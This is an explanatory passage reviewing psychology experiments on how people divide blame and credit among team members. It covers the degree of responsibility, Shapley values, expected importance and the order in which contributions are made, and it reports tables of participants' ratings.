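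Participants played under one of three rules. Under the first rule, the team lost if its errors added up to more than 6. Under the second, it lost if any player was off by more than 2. Under the third, it won if at least one player was exactly right.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared three predictions. People might match responsibility to the size of each player's error. They might apply the but-for test, giving 10 to a player who could have changed the result on their own and 0 to everyone else. Or they might follow the degree of responsibility, multiplied by 10 to fit the scale. The table shows the predictions for a team that lost under the second rule.

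| Prediction | Player off by 4 | Player off by 3 | Player off by 2 | Player off by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the error | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility × 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The two least accurate players both exceeded the limit, so neither could have saved the round alone.

The degree of responsibility fit the ratings best. Its median correlation with a participant's 40 ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching. It fit best for 52 participants, and matching fit best for the other 17.

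But participants also cared about the size of the errors when it didn't affect the result. Under the second rule, they blamed a player who was off by 4 more than one who was off by 3. Gerstenberg (2009) replicated the main result in an unpublished master's thesis, *The allocation of responsibility amongst multiple causes*, and also asked participants to reverse the outcome of each round by changing the players' answers as little as possible. They regarded several small changes as closer to what had happened than one large one. Chockler and Halpern's original measure counts only the number of changes, so it treats the one large change as closer.

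### A meal with a spare starter

All the players in the triangle game had the same role, so a simpler explanation was also possible. When more players fail, people may blame each one less because each has a lower degree of responsibility for the loss, or just because they divide a fixed amount of blame equally among the players who failed. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) separated the two explanations in *Finding fault* by giving team members different roles.

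In the first experiment, four chefs each prepare one dish for a meal. The meal succeeds if the main course, the dessert and at least one of two starters succeed. Eighty-three education students in Jerusalem rated how much each chef was to blame for a failed meal. In the second experiment, 61 psychology students in London rated the players in a computer game with the same structure. The table gives the results for A, who made one of the starters or had the equivalent role in the game, and who failed in every case.

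| Who succeeded | Equal division of blame | Degree of responsibility | Mean blame, chefs (7-point scale) | Mean blame, game (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| The other starter | 1/3 | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| The main course | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| The main course and dessert | 1/2 | 1 | – | 6.95 |

If the other starter succeeds, the meal no longer needs A's. A's starter becomes critical only if the other starter fails and the main course and dessert succeed, which requires three changes. A's degree of responsibility therefore falls, whereas equal division predicts a rise because fewer chefs share the blame. Blame fell in both experiments, so participants must have considered how the dishes combine.

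The numbers fit less well. Blame did not rise significantly when only the main course succeeded, although A's degree of responsibility rose from 1/3 to 1/2. When both the main course and the dessert succeeded, the degree was three times as high as when neither did, but the mean rating was only about a fifth higher.

Another mismatch led Zultan and colleagues to change the measure. When all four fail, everyone has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, but participants blamed the makers of the main course and dessert more than the makers of the starters. Zultan and colleagues suggest that this is because the main course and dessert can each become critical in more ways. The main course becomes critical if the dessert and either starter succeed, while a starter becomes critical only if the main course and dessert both succeed.

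In their revised measure, each smallest set of changes that would make the act critical counts as a path. If there are paths with n₁, n₂, … changes, the number of changes k in the original formula becomes

$$N=\frac{1}{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}+\cdots}$$

and the degree is 1/(N + 1), or 1 if the act is already critical. The main course has two paths of two changes each, so N = 1 and its degree rises to 1/2. Each starter has only one path and stays at 1/3.

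Zultan and colleagues tested the revision on 40 people recruited online, using a game in which the team wins if D succeeds and either C succeeds or both A and B do. The table gives the scores when all four fail. It also includes Shapley values, which they did not test, calculated with the four failures as players.

| Player | Original degree | Revised degree | Shapley value | Mean blame (0–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
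| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 13.00 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 13.35 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 15.35 |
| D | 1/2 | 3/5 | 7/12 | 19.25 |

The revised degree and the Shapley value both rank D above C, as participants did. When B succeeded and the others failed, C's mean blame dropped to 11.87, which surprised the researchers. The Shapley value fits this drop, since C's value falls from 1/4 to 1/6, while neither version of C's degree changes.

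However, the Shapley value predicts blame badly when only C succeeds. The team then needs only D's success, so adding A's failure to any set of failures changes nothing, and A's share is 0. Participants still gave A a mean blame of 8.13 out of 20. They also didn't divide a fixed total, since the four mean ratings in the table add up to about 61, about three times the top of the scale. But they rated each player on a separate slider and weren't asked to divide anything.

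### How important a person was expected to be

If any one bystander could have rescued a victim and nobody helped, each bystander has a degree of responsibility of 1, however many there were. Yet people typically feel less responsible when others could also have helped. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) explain this by combining *pivotality*, which is how close an act came to making the difference, with *criticality*, which is how important the person's contribution seemed before anyone acted. "Expected importance" is a clearer name for criticality, because they call an act pivotal when it is critical as things stand.

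Their model is a weighted average plus a constant:

$$\text{responsibility}=a+w\,C+(1-w)\,P$$

Here C is expected importance and P is Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the constant a adjusts the general level of the ratings.

The researchers considered two ways to calculate C. The first is the probability that the person's act decides the result if everyone else is equally likely to succeed or fail. In a team of four, this is (1/2)³ = 1/8, whether the team needs all four successes or only one. The second is a simple rule that gives 1 to anyone whose success is necessary and divides 1 equally among people who can replace one another. C is then 1 for each player if the team needs all four successes and 1/4 if it needs only one.

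Forty participants recruited online first rated how critical one player was in several teams. Their ratings correlated at 0.97 with the simple rule and at 0.62 with the probability of being decisive.

The same people then rated that player's responsibility in 36 situations, grouped into nine sets of four. In two of the sets, either C or P was constant while the other varied.

| Expected importance, C | Degree of responsibility, P | Mean ratings (0–100) |
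|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 31 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 48 and 54 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 25 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 58 and 66 |
| 1 | 1 | 82 and 90 |

Both considerations clearly matter. Equal weights and a constant of −14 come within six points of all eight ratings.

But equal weights do not fit every case. Suppose all four members of a team fail. If the team needed all of them to succeed, each has an expected importance (C) of 1 and a degree of responsibility (P) of 1/4. If one success would have been enough, each has C = 1/4 and P = 1. Equal weights give the same score in both cases, and P alone is four times as high in the second, but participants gave the higher rating in the first. Lagnado and colleagues account for this by supposing that people gave expected importance more weight in this set, and they let the weight w vary between sets when plotting the model's predictions. This makes a close fit easier to achieve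 but leaves no fixed weight to use in a new case.

Across all 36 situations, the combined model's predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the mean ratings. The correlation was 0.77 for the degree of responsibility alone and 0.67 for expected importance alone. Replacing the degree with a but-for test lowered the combined correlation only to 0.89, because the two measures gave similar predictions in most of these situations. Stronger evidence for the degree is that people gave substantial ratings to players who could not have changed the result by themselves, and gave higher ratings when fewer other changes would have made those players critical.

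Even the combined model omits the number of changes that would have been needed to stop a player from being critical. In one set, participants gave a player 95 points for a loss in one situation and 84 in another, although C and P were both 1 in each. One situation would have required three changes and the other only one.

For uncertain cases such as the reservoir, Lagnado and colleagues suggest calculating expected importance differently, as 1 minus the ratio of the outcome's probability without the contribution to its probability with it. Tuesday's release was certain, and the earlier probabilities were 1/2 for B's release and 1/4 for rain, so the flood had probability 5/8 with Monday's release and 1/8 without it. This gives Monday's release C = 4/5. Its degree of responsibility is 1/2, so its score is 0.65 with equal weights and no constant.

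B's release on Wednesday makes the flood certain. Without it, the flood would have had probability 1/4, so the release has C = 3/4. It scores 0.625. By Thursday, the town will flood whether or not it rains, so the rain has C = 0 and scores only 0.25, although its degree of responsibility is still 1/2. The model now distinguishes earlier from later events, provided we assess each event's importance just before it happens.

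### The first contributor and the last

*Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) uses a scenario from earlier work by Miller and Gunasegaram. Jones and Cooper each toss a coin, and both win $1,000 if the coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails. When participants were asked who would blame the other more, 92 per cent chose Jones, who had tossed first.

Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposed that people judge each event's causal role by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. Jones's toss left the probability of winning at 1/2, while Cooper's reduced it to 0, so Cooper's should seem more causal. In other sequences, the first event changes the probability most and should seem most causal. Four experiments with college students supported both predictions.

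In the reservoir case, this is the calendar-order rule with probabilities. Suppose an observer expects no release from A until she makes it, and again gives B's release a probability of 1/2 and rain 1/4. The probability of a flood rises from 0 to 1/8 on Monday, to 5/8 on Tuesday and to 1 on Wednesday. A's releases account for 5/8 of the rise, B's release for 3/8 and the rain for none. Mu and Najib's method gave A and B these same shares.

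People consider more than probability, however. *When contributions make a difference* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) describes an experiment by Mandel in which someone poisons a victim, who then dies in a car crash. Participants chose the crash as the cause, although the poison had already made death certain. They distinguished pre-emption from overdetermination, which the plain Shapley value does not capture. People also prefer voluntary acts to physical events as causes, even when both change the probability of the outcome equally, so they would probably treat the rain differently from B's release.

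In their own experiments, Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested how people assign responsibility when the last contributor can no longer affect the result. Forty-one participants judged 32 teams of three athletes in an invented sport. Each athlete scored up to 10 points, and a team needed 15 to qualify for the Olympics. The athletes competed in turn and knew their teammates' earlier scores. The third athlete could not change the result if the first two had scored a total of 4 or less (the team had already lost) or 15 or more (it had already qualified).

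The clearest comparison comes from teams whose three athletes all had the same score. The table shows how far the third athlete's mean rating, on a scale of 0 to 10, differed from the average for the first two.

| | Result still open | Result already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for a loss | +0.11 | −1.97 |
| Credit for a win | −0.71 | −2.79 |

A second experiment used the same scores, but its 78 participants were told that the athletes did not know one another's results. The differences in the settled cases almost disappeared, whether the athletes competed in turn or at the same time. The third athlete's knowledge therefore seems to matter more than her place in the order.

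This finding gives less support than it first seems to for the definition by Triantafyllou and colleagues, under which B's score at the reservoir fell from 1/2 to 0 if B had read the water level. The athletes' result was already settled, while B could see that one more unit might cause a flood. Gerstenberg and Lagnado also suggest that an athlete may score poorly in a hopeless contest only because they stopped trying. This is a fair excuse in sport, but hardly one for somebody who knowingly adds water to a filling reservoir.

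Even when the result was already settled, participants gave the third athlete more credit and less blame for a good score than for a bad one. Gerstenberg and Lagnado think people consider whether the same performance would have mattered if the teammates had scored somewhat differently.

Economists have studied how the order of actions affects responsibility by letting participants impose monetary punishments on one another. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014), people voted in turn on an outcome that could harm a group of recipients, who could then punish individual voters. The recipients punished pivotal voters significantly more than non-pivotal ones. Some voters also appeared to vote strategically to leave the pivotal vote to someone later. If people assign responsibility this way, their judgments fit the calendar-order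 rule better than the degree of responsibility or the Shapley value, because both members of the majority in a 2–1 vote are equally necessary, even when the last vote settles the result.

Later experiments cast doubt on the finding. A thesis from Hamburg, *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, failed to replicate it and found that recipients punished people according to how unkind their decisions were. Caputo and Duch (2024), in *Pivotal Decision Maker, Agenda Power and Collective Responsibility Attribution*, added a stage in which one decision-maker chose which proposal the others would vote on. They found weaker evidence that people hold the pivotal voter responsible.

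### When the same person acts twice

None of these experiments compares one person's repeated acts with the same acts by several people. Zultan and colleagues propose such a study, with a decathlete or a chef who prepares every dish as the one person.

A small change to their cooking experiment would test the measures. Suppose one chef makes both the main course and the dessert, two others make a starter each, and all four dishes fail. If a single variable represents everything the first chef did, her conduct becomes critical once either starter succeeds, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2. The m/k measure gives her 2/3, since she controls two of the three dishes that would have to change. Her two dishes have Shapley values of 5/12 each, or 5/6 in total, but if she counts as one player, her value is 2/3. Comparing participants' ratings of her with their ratings of two chefs who each made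 one of those two dishes would show whether people treat the failures as separate or judge her conduct as a whole.

### Describing judgments and setting rules

Experiments like these test how well a measure describes people's judgments, but a measure that describes them well can still be a bad rule for assigning blame. In Spellman's experiments, the order in which students *learned* about the events affected their judgments, but a court's division of damages should not depend on which witness spoke first. Lagnado and colleagues suspect that people assign responsibility partly to encourage better behaviour in future. A coach may have good reason to be hardest on the player the team could not do without, even if that player came no closer than anyone else to changing the last result.

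A measure of responsibility can also be useful even if it matches people's judgments poorly, for example for checking how robust a system is or splitting a repair bill.

Experimental evidence matters most when intuition is the main argument for a measure. Even then it has limits, because students and online volunteers judging harmless games may judge assassins differently. But participants held a member of a failed team more responsible when every member had needed to succeed than when one success would have been enough, whereas the degree of responsibility is higher in the second case. Its defenders therefore cannot assume that it measures what people mean by "responsible".
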